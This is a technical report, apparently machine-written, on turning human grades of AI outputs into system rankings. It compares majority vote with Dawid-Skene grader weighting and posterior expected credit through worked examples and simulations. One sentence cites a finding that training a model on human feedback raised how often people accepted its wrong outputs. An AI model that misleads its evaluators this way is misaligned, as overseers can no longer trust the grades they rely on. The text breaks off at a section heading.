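# Majority voting and grader weighting in ranking AI systems from human grades

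## How human grades become a ranking

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces. Researchers and developers use it for questions a computer cannot simply check, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article or which of two chatbots gave better advice. People disagree about such questions, so an evaluation usually collects several judgements of each output. Evaluators must then combine these judgements before they can rank the systems.

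In this report, a grader is a person who judges outputs, also called an annotator, rater or judge. A system is an AI model or agent being ranked. An item is one output of one system on one task.

Most evaluations combine grades by majority vote, which counts every grader equally and gives each item the grade that most of its graders chose. The alternative, grader weighting, estimates how accurate, lenient or strict each grader is, often from the grades alone, and corrects for it. Statisticians developed the main version in the 1970s for medical records, and evaluators of AI systems have recently adopted it. The two methods sometimes rank the same systems differently. Grader weighting may have measured quality better, or the difference may come from which graders graded which items, or from chance. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each method does to the grades.

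### From a table of grades to an order

Suppose two systems, X and Y, each answer four questions. Three graders, Ana, Ben and Chloe, mark every answer as a pass (1) or a fail (0).

| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
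| Y4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each item's three grades are combined into one score. A system's score is the average of its item scores, and systems are ranked by that average. Under majority vote, X scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.50 and Y scores the same, so they tie.

Majority vote needs only the grades, which is much of its appeal. But Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a tutorial on combining judgements, that it implicitly assumes graders are equally reliable and judge independently. They add that, because of cost, items often get too few grades for a vote to be very useful.

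Majority voting also needs a tie rule, which picks a grade when no grade has a majority. Three graders can't tie on a pass/fail question, but they can on a three-point scale if each chooses a different grade. With two graders, every disagreement is a tie. An evaluator might award the lower of the tied grades, the higher, or the midpoint, or toss a coin. A rule that always awards the lower grade most hurts the system with the most tied items, so the tie rule alone can change the ranking.

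The small table also shows how much information a majority vote discards. All three graders passed X1 and only two passed Y1, but both count as a full pass. X3 and Y3 both count as complete fails, although Ben passed X3. Averaging the raw grades instead would give X 8 passes out of 12 (0.67) and Y 4 out of 12 (0.33), whereas the vote gives them equal scores. Whether that gap is real depends on how one judges Ben's and Chloe's grading, since Ben passed six of the eight answers and Chloe passed two.

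### Weights when the accuracies are known

Suppose, unrealistically, that someone knows how often each grader is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the classical answer, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. Take a yes/no question, graders who err independently, and two answers that are equally likely before anyone looks. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes is then a weighted vote in which a grader with accuracy p gets the weight

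w = log(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the grader is right.

A grader who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. If the strong grader passes an answer and two weak ones fail it, the pass wins by 2.20 to 0.81.

Multiplying the probabilities directly gives the same result. If the answer deserves a pass, the strong grader was right and both weak ones were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it deserves a fail, the strong grader was wrong and both weak ones were right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A pass is four times as likely, so its probability is 80%. The logarithm only turns the multiplication into addition. Six weak graders would have to agree to outvote the strong one.

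For this panel, the gain from weighting is large. A majority vote among the three graders gets 79.2% of items right, while the weighted vote always follows the strong grader and gets 90%. Adding the two weak graders with equal weight is therefore worse than leaving them out.

At p = 0.5 the weight is zero, so a grader who guesses at random has no effect on the result. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a pass from a grader who is usually wrong counts as evidence for a fail. If all graders are equally accurate, and better than a coin toss, their weights are equal and the weighted vote is a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of several language models, proves that the plain majority is the best possible rule in this case. The argument for weighting therefore depends on graders differing in accuracy and on someone being able to measure the differences.

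A grader's accuracy is hard to determine, even with an answer key. Berend and Kontorovich consider graders who have each answered some test questions, and estimate each grader's accuracy as the share of right answers. They show that no single rule is then best for every possible set of true accuracies. Small tests can also produce infinite weights. A grader who answered all three test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and a weight of log(1/0), and so would overrule everybody else on every later question. For very small tests, they analyse a different weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is never more than one half, so it cannot become infinite, but for the same reason it cannot make full use of one outstanding grader.

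### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most evaluations of AI systems have no answer key, which is why they need human graders. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records, where the patient's "true" response was not available. Their model, which is still the standard one, estimates each observer's error rates without that response.

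The model describes a grader by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the grader reports each grade, given the true grade. For pass/fail grades, the matrix has one row for answers that deserve a pass and one for answers that deserve a fail, and each row shows how often the grader passes and fails those answers. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix separates kinds of error. A lenient grader is nearly always right about good answers and often wrong about bad ones, and a strict grader is the reverse. The model also has a share for each true grade, which is the proportion of all items that deserve it.

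If somebody supplied these numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true grade for any item. Multiply the share of the grade by each grader's probability of reporting what they reported, do this for every possible true grade, and divide by the total:

P(true grade c | grades) ∝ share of c × Π over graders of P(grader reports this grade | true grade c).

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the majority is probably wrong. One category covers 20% of items and the other covers 80%. Two graders choose the rare category and a third chooses the common one. The first two label rare items correctly 75% and 65% of the time, but they also label common items as rare 40% and 30% of the time. The third labels only 10% of rare items as common and labels 80% of common items correctly. Multiplying each category's share by the probabilities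 of the three graders' choices gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for the rare category and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for the common one. The majority's choice therefore has a probability of 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) ≈ 0.11.

We can count each grader's errors if we know the true grades, and we can work out the true grades from the graders' error rates, but at the start we know neither. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at one of them, then alternates between the two calculations until the answers stop changing.

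The maximisation step estimates probabilities by counting, at first treating the majority grades as true. In the small table, four items then count as true passes (X1, X2, Y1, Y2), and Ben passed all four. The other four count as true fails, and he failed only two of them. With counts this small, raw proportions can be exactly 0 or 1, so analysts usually add a small made-up count to every cell. Adding one to each gives Ben a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.83 of passing a good answer and (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.50 of failing a bad one. The share of true passes is (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.50.

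| Grader | Passes an answer that deserves a pass | Fails an answer that deserves a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 0.50 | 0.83 |

So Ben comes out lenient and Chloe strict. The expectation step uses these figures in Bayes' rule for each item. Ana and Ben passed Y1 and Chloe failed it. The product for a true pass is 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.174. For a true fail it is 0.50 × 0.17 × 0.50 × 0.83 = 0.035, where the last factor is 0.83 because Chloe fails 83% of bad answers. The odds are five to one for a pass, a probability of 0.83. This equals Ana's accuracy because Ben's lenient pass and Chloe's strict fail cancel each other, leaving only Ana's grade to affect the result.

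The next round counts each grader's errors again, this time treating Y1 as 0.83 of a pass and 0.17 of a fail. After enough rounds, the probabilities stop changing noticeably.

| Items | Majority grade | Probability of a true pass after one round | After the rounds settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| X3, X4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Y1, Y2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Y3, Y4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

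Eight items are too few for any of these results to be trustworthy, and they depend much more on the made-up counts than on the grades. Ana sided with the majority every time, yet her final estimated accuracy is 0.69. Without the made-up counts, the same procedure would put her accuracy at exactly 1 after the first count, her grades would determine the result for every item, and the calculation would end where it began, at the majority vote.

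The more numbers a model has to estimate, the more data it needs. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) counts (JK + 1)(K − 1) free numbers in the model for J graders and K grades, which is 7 for three graders with pass/fail grades and 392 for sixty-five graders on a three-point scale. Each grader accounts for six of those 392, so a grader who judged only a dozen items provides a dozen observations for estimating six numbers. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models on four data sets and found that those that describe individual graders generally did better than those that do not. They also found that a model that fits each grader entirely separately can overfit, which means it treats chance patterns in the data as traits of the grader. A common remedy pulls each grader's estimates towards the average grader, most strongly for graders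 who gave few grades.

Grading more items does not always help, because some quantities are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data would determine them. Three pass/fail graders can produce eight patterns of grades, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Two graders give three for five unknowns, and a single grader gives one for three. Hanada and Futami (2026) state in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that one grader, or two with no further information about the items, is usually not enough, while three or more can be if they are informative, meaning that their grades depend at least somewhat on the truth.

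Even with three graders, one ambiguity remains. The model fits the grades equally well if the meanings of pass and fail are swapped throughout, so that every accurate grader is treated as usually wrong. Hanada and Futami resolve this by assuming, for at least one grader, whether the judgements tend to be right or wrong. Starting EM from the majority vote has a similar effect in practice, since it starts from the interpretation in which most graders are usually right, but it won't help if most of them aren't. Passonneau and Carpenter note that a few graders who always answer wrongly are as useful to the model as honest ones, but that with too many of them it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

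The starting point also matters because EM can get stuck. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) points out that it can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than another further away. This makes EM somewhat less reliable than Dawid and Skene suggested when they called it a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting estimates. In the 2014 paper's experiments, starting from estimates computed from the statistics of the grades worked better than starting at random.

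In such a model, a grader's "accuracy" means agreement with the consensus that the model itself inferred, without any comparison with the truth. Paun and colleagues define it as the proportion of a grader's judgements that match the inferred grades. If most graders share a wrong idea of what makes a good summary, the one grader who has it right will be rated inaccurate and given less weight.

### What the model takes for granted

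The Dawid-Skene model assumes that graders' errors are independent given the true grade. Suppose two graders, each 80% accurate, both pass an answer, and true passes and fails are equally common. If they judged independently, the odds that the answer deserves a pass are 16 to 1. If the second grader copied the first, or both misread the instructions in the same way, the odds are only 4 to 1, but the model would still calculate them as 16 to 1.

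This can also fail without copying, because people can make the same mistakes on hard items. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which people marked names in text, and different people kept missing the same difficult names. Their agreement looked like accuracy but was partly shared error. Such errors distort the estimates of people's accuracy as well as the verdicts, since the model rates people as more accurate when they agree.

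It also assumes that a grader behaves the same way throughout. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the condition that a grader's response depends on an item only through its true label. The identity of the system must therefore make no difference, so a grader who fails 17% of the good answers from X must also fail 17% of the good answers from Y.

When the aim is to rank systems, this is the assumption to worry about, as the small table shows. If the majority grades are true, Ben's two lenient passes both went to X, and Chloe's two harsh fails both went to Y. If their errors had fallen on eligible items at random, each of these patterns would occur one time in six, and both together one time in 36. The model has to treat this as luck. But Ben may like X's writing style and Chloe may dislike Y's. In that case, X and Y could be equally good, and any lead the model gives X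 would come from two people's tastes. Counting each grader's dissents separately for each system is a simple way to check for this without a model.

Rasch models are simpler and give each grader a single number for severity. More specialised models of pairwise votes estimate a voter's ability to pick the better of two answers. Both leave open whether a grader treats all systems alike.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most graders are spammers, who answer without regard to the item. In that case the majority vote does not converge on the truth, while the error of the Dawid-Skene estimate shrinks exponentially. The paper also finds that majority voting, unlike the Dawid-Skene estimate, is robust when the Dawid-Skene model is wrong. The case for weighting is therefore strongest when graders differ greatly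 in reliability and their errors follow the pattern the model assumes. An evaluator can usually check the first condition much more easily than the second.

### Keeping the probabilities

After EM finishes, each item has a probability for each possible true grade. The usual next step is to keep only the most probable grade; we call this method the hard Dawid-Skene variant. In the small table, it gives the same grades as majority voting, so X and Y tie again at 0.50.

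Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, a method for ranking AI systems from human grades, skip that step. They fit essentially the Dawid-Skene model, with small added counts as above, and then score each item by what they call posterior expected credit. This is the average score over the item's possible true grades, each weighted by its estimated probability:

credit(item) = Σ over grades c of P(true grade c | grades) × v(c).

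Here v(c) is the number of points grade c is worth, for instance 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. If the probabilities of these three grades are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, the hard variant gives the item the full point, while posterior expected credit gives it 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.625. A system's score is the average credit across its items.

Under this rule, X scores (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.31 + 0.31)/4, or about 0.59, and Y scores about 0.41. X and Y are no longer tied, although no item's most probable grade has changed.

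The raw averages of 0.67 and 0.33 already separated the systems without a model of the graders, so the separation doesn't show that the model helped. Posterior expected credit differs from majority vote in two ways, because it weights the graders and doesn't round each item to a single grade. The hard variant helps separate these effects because it weights the graders but still rounds. A plain average of the grades would also help, because it neither weights the graders nor rounds. Bonagiri and colleagues include the hard variant in their comparisons but not the plain average.

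The procedure starts by giving every grader the same nearly perfect confusion matrix and estimating the shares of the true grades from the majority vote. After the fit, it bootstraps a margin of error for each system's score by resampling the system's items with replacement and recomputing the average 1,000 times. The published algorithm reuses the credits already computed when it resamples, so the intervals cover chance variation in which items a system faced but not uncertainty about the graders. Uncertainty about the graders may well be the larger part of the total uncertainty when each person gave few grades.

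### Comparing rankings

To say how far two rankings differ, most of this literature uses Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems and check whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six systems make 15 pairs, so if the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent systems, tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. With two systems there is only one pair, so tau can only be 1 or −1. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.

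Kendall's tau measures only agreement about order. An evaluation may be meant to find the correct grade for each item, the correct score for each system, or the correct order of the systems, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. If a method wrongly passes one of a system's answers and wrongly fails another, the errors cancel out and the system's score is still correct. If every score is 0.1 too high, the order is still correct. A method can grade 99 items in 100 correctly and still reverse two close systems, if the remaining errors all favour the weaker one.

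In one simulation by Bonagiri and colleagues, where the truth is known and each item has three grades, posterior expected credit had the largest squared error in the systems' scores but came closest, on average, to their true order. Its error was 0.0057, against 0.0048 for majority vote and 0.0036 for hard Dawid-Skene, while its average tau was 0.992, against 0.985 and 0.984. With six systems, that is about one swap of neighbours in every 17 simulated evaluations instead of one in every eight or nine. The paper presents its error figures as measuring how well each method recovers item labels, but they measure error in system scores, so they don't show which method grades single items best.

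Bonagiri and colleagues mainly want a ranking to be stable, meaning that it changes little when the grading is repeated or some graders are left out. Their definition of stability is based on leaving graders out. They rank the systems using all the graders, rank them again using a random subset of graders of a fixed size, and compute tau-b between the two rankings. A method's stability is the average tau-b over all such subsets, and 1 means that the ranking never changes. For real data sets, they instead report the spread of each system's rank across subsets, where a lower spread means a more stable ranking.

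The ranking from the small table is unstable in the same way. If ties count as fails, majority vote puts X ahead by 0.50 to 0 when Ben is left out, but the systems tie at 0.50 when Chloe is left out instead.

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that majority vote is inherently unstable. If even one item is decided by a single vote, removing that voter can flip it, so the expected stability is below 1. The argument also requires scores close enough for a flipped item to reorder the systems, a condition their proof sketch includes. When one system leads by thirty points, a few flipped items don't change the ranking. The paper shows that its own method's ranking stabilises as the number of items grows without limit, provided that the model is right, its parameters are identifiable and no two systems are exactly equal. That is a reasonable property to want, but we can infer little from it about an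 evaluation with 40 items or graders who favour one system's style.

A stable ranking also isn't necessarily correct. A method that ignored the grades and listed the systems alphabetically would have a stability of exactly 1. Similarly, if nearly all graders prefer long answers, every subset of them will too, and the system with the longest answers will rank first each time, even if the extra length adds nothing.

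## When weighting can change the order: a worked example and a simulation

Grader weighting can change the order of two systems mainly when the graders' errors affect some systems more than others. Large errors that affect every system equally can distort a ranking less than small errors that favour one system.

### Leniency alone keeps the order

Call an output good if it deserves a pass and bad if it deserves a fail. Suppose that the majority of a panel passes good outputs with probability s and bad ones with probability f. If a share q of a system's outputs is good, the system earns passes at a rate of sq from its good outputs and f(1 − q) from its bad ones. Its expected score is therefore

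score = sq + f(1 − q) = f + (s − f)q.

If s and f are the same for systems X and Y, the f at the front cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

score of X − score of Y = (s − f) × (q of X − q of Y).

As long as s is above f, the better system has the higher expected score. Leniency and strictness shift all the scores and shrink the gaps, but they cannot reverse the order. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation and applies it to both human graders and machine judges.

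Suppose two accurate graders each pass 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and a lenient third grader passes 95% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones. A good output wins a majority if both accurate graders pass it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if only one does and the lenient grader agrees (0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171). The probability that a good output wins a majority is therefore s = 0.81 + 0.171 = 0.981. For a bad output, the probability is f = 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.10. If 70% of X's outputs and 60% of Y's are good, X scores 0.717 and Y scores 0.629.

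Now suppose an evaluator knows all three graders' exact error rates and uses Bayes' rule instead of a vote. With the same number of outputs from each system, 65% of all outputs are good.

| | X | Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good outputs | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Plain average of the grades | 0.712 | 0.643 | 0.068 |
| Majority vote | 0.717 | 0.629 | 0.088 |
| Most probable grade, error rates known | 0.717 | 0.629 | 0.088 |
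| Posterior expected credit, error rates known | 0.691 | 0.609 | 0.083 |

The third and fourth rows are identical because perfect knowledge of the graders changes no verdict. The lenient grader can't outweigh the accurate graders when they agree, and when they split, both methods follow the lenient grader. Posterior expected credit pulls both systems' scores towards 0.65 because it starts every item, from either system, at the overall share of good outputs.

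The same algebra applies to any rule that scores an item from its grades, with the rule's average scores for good and bad outputs in place of s and f. Under balanced grading, the same graders grade every system equally often. If they also treat all systems alike, majority vote and grader weighting should agree on the order once there are enough items, as long as each method scores good outputs higher on average than bad ones. With few items, weighting may still help if it widens the gap between those averages relative to the noise.

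Ranking graders by s − f, known as Youden's J, can give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a set of responses in which 8.3% break a rule. One catches 76% of violations and clears 85% of the other responses, for a J of 0.61 and an accuracy of 85%. The other catches 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49 and an accuracy of 90%. The second judge is more accurate mostly because violations are rare, but it shrinks the differences between systems more.

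The results of *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, are consistent with the algebra. It compared six machine judges with a pool of human reviewers. The lenient judges scored AI-written solutions 6 to 18 points above the reviewers' average. This changed how many solutions passed, but the order of the systems was stable under every judge.

The guarantee covers only pass/fail grades. On a three-point scale, graders can be lenient about partly correct answers and accurate about all others, which raises the average score of partly correct answers only. Suppose half of X's answers are correct and half incorrect, for a true score of 0.50, while 90% of Y's are partly correct and 10% incorrect, for a true score of 0.45. If graders mark half of all partly correct answers as correct, Y's expected score rises to 0.675 and X's stays at 0.50. The order reverses even though every grader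 treated the two systems alike. A confusion matrix can in principle correct this, since it includes the probability that a grader marks a partly correct answer as correct.

### When lenient graders see more of one system

Even with pass/fail grades, the order can change if different people grade different systems. Suppose a lenient panel (s = 0.95, f = 0.50) grades Y and a strict one (s = 0.80, f = 0.05) grades X. Y scores 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.77 and X scores 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.575, so Y leads by almost 20 points even though it is the weaker system.

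Y can come out ahead even if each panel grades some outputs from both systems. If the lenient panel grades 62% of Y's outputs and 38% of X's, and the strict panel grades the rest, the two systems are about level. Any greater imbalance puts Y ahead.

An evaluator who knows s and f for each panel can solve the score equation for q:

q = (score − f) / (s − f).

This gives (0.77 − 0.50)/0.45 = 0.60 for Y and (0.575 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.70 for X, which are the true shares. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI systems graded by machine judges. Since nobody knows s and f exactly, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates them from a calibration set of items whose true grades are known.

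Dividing by s − f also magnifies random error. If each system has 100 independent outputs and s and f are known exactly, X's corrected lead of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the corrected ranking would be wrong nearly one time in five.

Posterior expected credit makes a smaller correction. With the two panels' true error rates and an overall share of 0.65, it gives X 0.676 and Y 0.636, so the order is right again, but the gap is less than half its true size. When the error rates are known, a system's expected credit equals the overall share plus a fraction of the system's distance from it. The fraction depends on how informative the graders are, and here it is about 0.51 for the strict panel and 0.28 for the lenient one.

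Because the fractions differ, two systems on the same side of the average can be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose other systems keep the overall share of good outputs at 0.65. A system with 90% good outputs gets 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.72 from the lenient panel, while a system with 80% gets 0.65 + 0.51 × 0.15 = 0.73 from the strict one. The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover 0.90 and 0.80. When grading is unbalanced, posterior expected credit can therefore rank systems wrongly even with perfect knowledge of every grader.

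### Errors that depend on the system

Balanced grading can still produce the wrong order if the same people make errors at different rates on different systems. Suppose 70% of X's outputs and 60% of Y's are good. Graders pass 90% of good outputs from either system, but they pass 10% of X's bad outputs and 35% of Y's, perhaps because Y's mistakes are better written. X then scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is lower than Y's score of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.68.

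*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the general condition for such a reversal. It takes the amount by which Y's pass rate exceeds X's on good outputs, and the same difference on bad outputs, and averages the two, weighted by Y's shares of good and bad outputs. The order reverses if this average favours the weaker system and is larger than the true gap multiplied by s − f for X. Here the average is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and the multiplied gap is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

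Applying the same correction to both systems can't repair this. Across both systems, the graders pass about 24% of bad outputs. Correcting both scores with that figure gives X about 0.63 and Y about 0.67, so the wrong system still leads, by three points instead of two. The correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides them by the same positive number, which never changes their order. The Dawid-Skene model has the same limitation, because it gives each grader one confusion matrix for all systems. If only one grader on a large panel favours Y, the model may reduce that grader's weight because they often disagree with the others. When most of the panel shares the preference, there is no such pattern of disagreement for the model to use.

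Most evidence on the size of these errors comes from machine judges, on tasks where an answer key or a software test determines which answers are correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge model, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's s − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model moved the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

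Li studied 35 coding agents on 250 software problems, using the programs' own tests as the reference. Three machine judges accepted failed solutions more often when a stronger agent had written them. On the same problems, the rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half. Errors in that direction tend to exaggerate true gaps, so they need not change the ranking. But in a separate test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap by penalising a procedural habit that did not affect the reference score. For human graders, Li cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on human feedback could raise the rate at which people accepted its wrong outputs.

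Graders can have different error rates on two systems without favouring either, because some tasks are harder to grade than others and the systems may succeed on different tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a new version of a system solves 12 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved, which makes it four points better. If s − f is 0.3 on the 12 gained tasks and 0.9 on the 8 lost ones, the expected difference in graded scores is (12 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.9)/100 = −0.036, or 3.6 points in favour of the old version. This example follows from one of Li's equations, in which the judge's errors depend on the task and on whether the output is good, but not on which system produced it.

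### Errors that graders share

Shared errors can make weighting less accurate than a simple majority vote. Suppose five graders are each right 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs. Two of them confer and always give the same grade, while the other three work independently. A majority vote is then right on 89.6% of items.

The Dawid-Skene model does worse here because it assumes that graders' errors are independent. Under that assumption, two graders who each pass some items and fail others would eventually disagree unless neither ever made a mistake. The best fit therefore gives every item the pair's grade, which is right only 80% of the time. Apart from the effect of any small added counts, the model estimates the pair's accuracy at 100% and that of each of the other three graders at 68%.

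In this example, X still leads Y under both methods. If the pair of graders also likes Y's style and passes half of Y's bad outputs instead of a fifth, majority vote still puts X first, by 0.658 to 0.637, but Dawid-Skene puts Y first. The Dawid-Skene score is the pair's pass rate, which is 0.62 for X and 0.68 for Y, so weighting turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. An evaluator who saw only the two rankings and the estimated accuracies would probably trust the wrong ranking.

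Knowing each judge's true accuracy does not solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, two of whom tend to vote alike while the third tends to vote differently. Even with each judge's true error rates, the independence model gives a label a probability of 0.968 for one combination of votes, when the correct probability is 0.038. That combination almost never occurs when the label is true, but error rates that describe each judge separately do not capture this.

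They also tested ten machine judges on three data sets. On toxic comments, a plain majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, a weighted vote that assumed independence 69.4%, and a model that allowed for dependence 79.2%. On news summaries, weighting raised accuracy from 56.1% to 73.7%, and allowing for dependence raised it to as much as 80.6%. These figures are for single items, and the experiments did not rank systems.

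Shared errors are common among machine judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human reference on 38 items in one data set, 8 in another and 4 in a third. If the judges' errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item in each data set. The paper notes that difficult items could produce the same pattern even if the judges had no flaw in common.

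### Chance

Perfect graders would also get some rankings wrong, because an evaluation includes only a sample of what a system can produce. With 100 independent outputs per system and true shares of 0.70 and 0.60, perfect grading puts the weaker system ahead about 7% of the time. The three-grader majority vote from the first example does so about 9% of the time.

Majority voting and weighting can also rank systems differently by chance alone. Suppose X and Y are each graded on 100 items, and X leads by two points under majority vote. Weighting then changes the verdict on ten of X's items and ten of Y's. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt X's lead, Y overtakes X 25% of the time and the systems tie 16% of the time. A reversal between close systems is therefore weak evidence that weighting has corrected an error.

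In Li's coding study, the judges' errors depended on the agent, but one could not have told this from the number of such reversals alone. The judges got the sign of the difference wrong in 11 of 60 comparisons between versions of a system (18%). Simulated judges with the same task-by-task difficulties, but whose errors did not depend on the agent, got it wrong in 21% of comparisons on average.

### Simulated graders

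Bonagiri and colleagues tested majority vote, the hard Dawid-Skene variant and posterior expected credit on simulated grades. They started from a base configuration and varied one factor at a time: the share of adversarial graders, the share of strict graders, the share of lenient graders, the share of hard items, the number of grades per item, or how far apart the six systems were in quality. Identical entries in their tables imply that the base configuration has five grades per item, widely spaced systems and 20% hard items. They do not state how many graders or items they simulated.

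They also don't define "ranking accuracy", but the figures match the share of system pairs in the right order. The table gives that share and the mean squared error of the systems' scores, in thousandths. MV is majority vote, DS is hard Dawid-Skene and PEC is posterior expected credit.

| Setting | Right order, % (MV / DS / PEC) | Squared error, thousandths (MV / DS / PEC) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial graders | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.9 | 2.02 / 1.38 / 2.05 |
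| 40% adversarial | 98.8 / 99.7 / 99.8 | 8.42 / 3.47 / 5.54 |
| 40% strict | 99.7 / 99.8 / 99.8 | 3.65 / 1.69 / 2.60 |
| 40% lenient | 99.5 / 99.7 / 99.7 | 4.44 / 1.87 / 2.86 |
| Systems close in quality | 96.9 / 97.6 / 97.6 | 0.59 / 0.46 / 0.72 |
| Three grades per item | 99.2 / 99.2 / 99.6 | 4.78 / 3.59 / 5.71 |
| Nine grades per item | 100.0 / 99.8 / 99.9 | 1.09 / 0.70 / 0.96 |

The results with 40% adversarial graders illustrate the algebra. The typical error in a system's score (root mean squared error) is about nine points out of 100 for majority vote, six for hard Dawid-Skene and seven for posterior expected credit. But majority vote still orders 98.8% of pairs correctly. With six systems, that is about one wrong pair in every five or six evaluations, compared with one in about 33 evaluations for posterior expected credit.

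Weighting should help most against adversarial graders because it can give them negative weights, while under majority vote the other graders can only outnumber them. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that if judges err independently, a judge's best weight is negative when s is below f.

The simulations don't include enough adversaries to reverse the majority's expected ranking. Suppose honest graders are right 90% of the time and adversaries report the opposite of what an honest grader would. If 40% of graders are adversaries, a random grade is right 58% of the time and a majority of five independent grades is right about 65% of the time, so s is still above f. At 60% adversaries, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and its expected ranking is reversed. Weighting would probably not help then, because it would tend to settle on the same reversed grades.

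Strict and lenient graders hardly affect the order under any method. Even when they make up 40% of the pool, the share of pairs ordered correctly differs between methods by at most 0.2 percentage points. That difference may be noise, since both Dawid-Skene variants fall from 99.9% with five grades per item to 99.7% with seven, and more grades should not make a ranking worse. The gains with 40% adversaries and with close systems are larger, at 0.7 to 1.0 points. With nine grades per item, majority vote makes no ordering errors and the other two methods make a few.

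Posterior expected credit has a larger score error than majority vote in six of the table's 24 rows, two of which appear to come from the same simulation. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that posterior expected credit consistently has the smaller error. The excess is largest with three grades per item. The pull towards the overall average would explain this, since it is strongest when there are few grades and the model is least certain about each item. The pull would also explain why the hard variant, which rounds each item to its most probable grade, has a smaller error than posterior expected credit in every row.

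A figure caption seems to have the labels "tight" and "wide" swapped. It lists qualities from 0.20 to 0.85 for the "tight" systems and from 0.50 to 0.75, in steps of 0.05, for the "wide" ones, but the second set is closer together. The results also fit a swap, because ordering errors are most frequent in the setting labelled "tight".

The simulations also measured ranking stability, for three to nine grades per item. Majority vote scored between 0.985 and 0.988. Hard Dawid-Skene and posterior expected credit scored between 0.989 and 0.992, and matched each other to three decimals at every number of grades. The small gain in stability therefore seems to come from weighting the graders, since keeping the probabilities added nothing measurable.

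In all six settings, the systems get equally lenient graders, and grader errors don't depend on the system. They therefore mainly test how well each method handles noise, and all three methods should find the right order here given enough data.

### The two stability propositions

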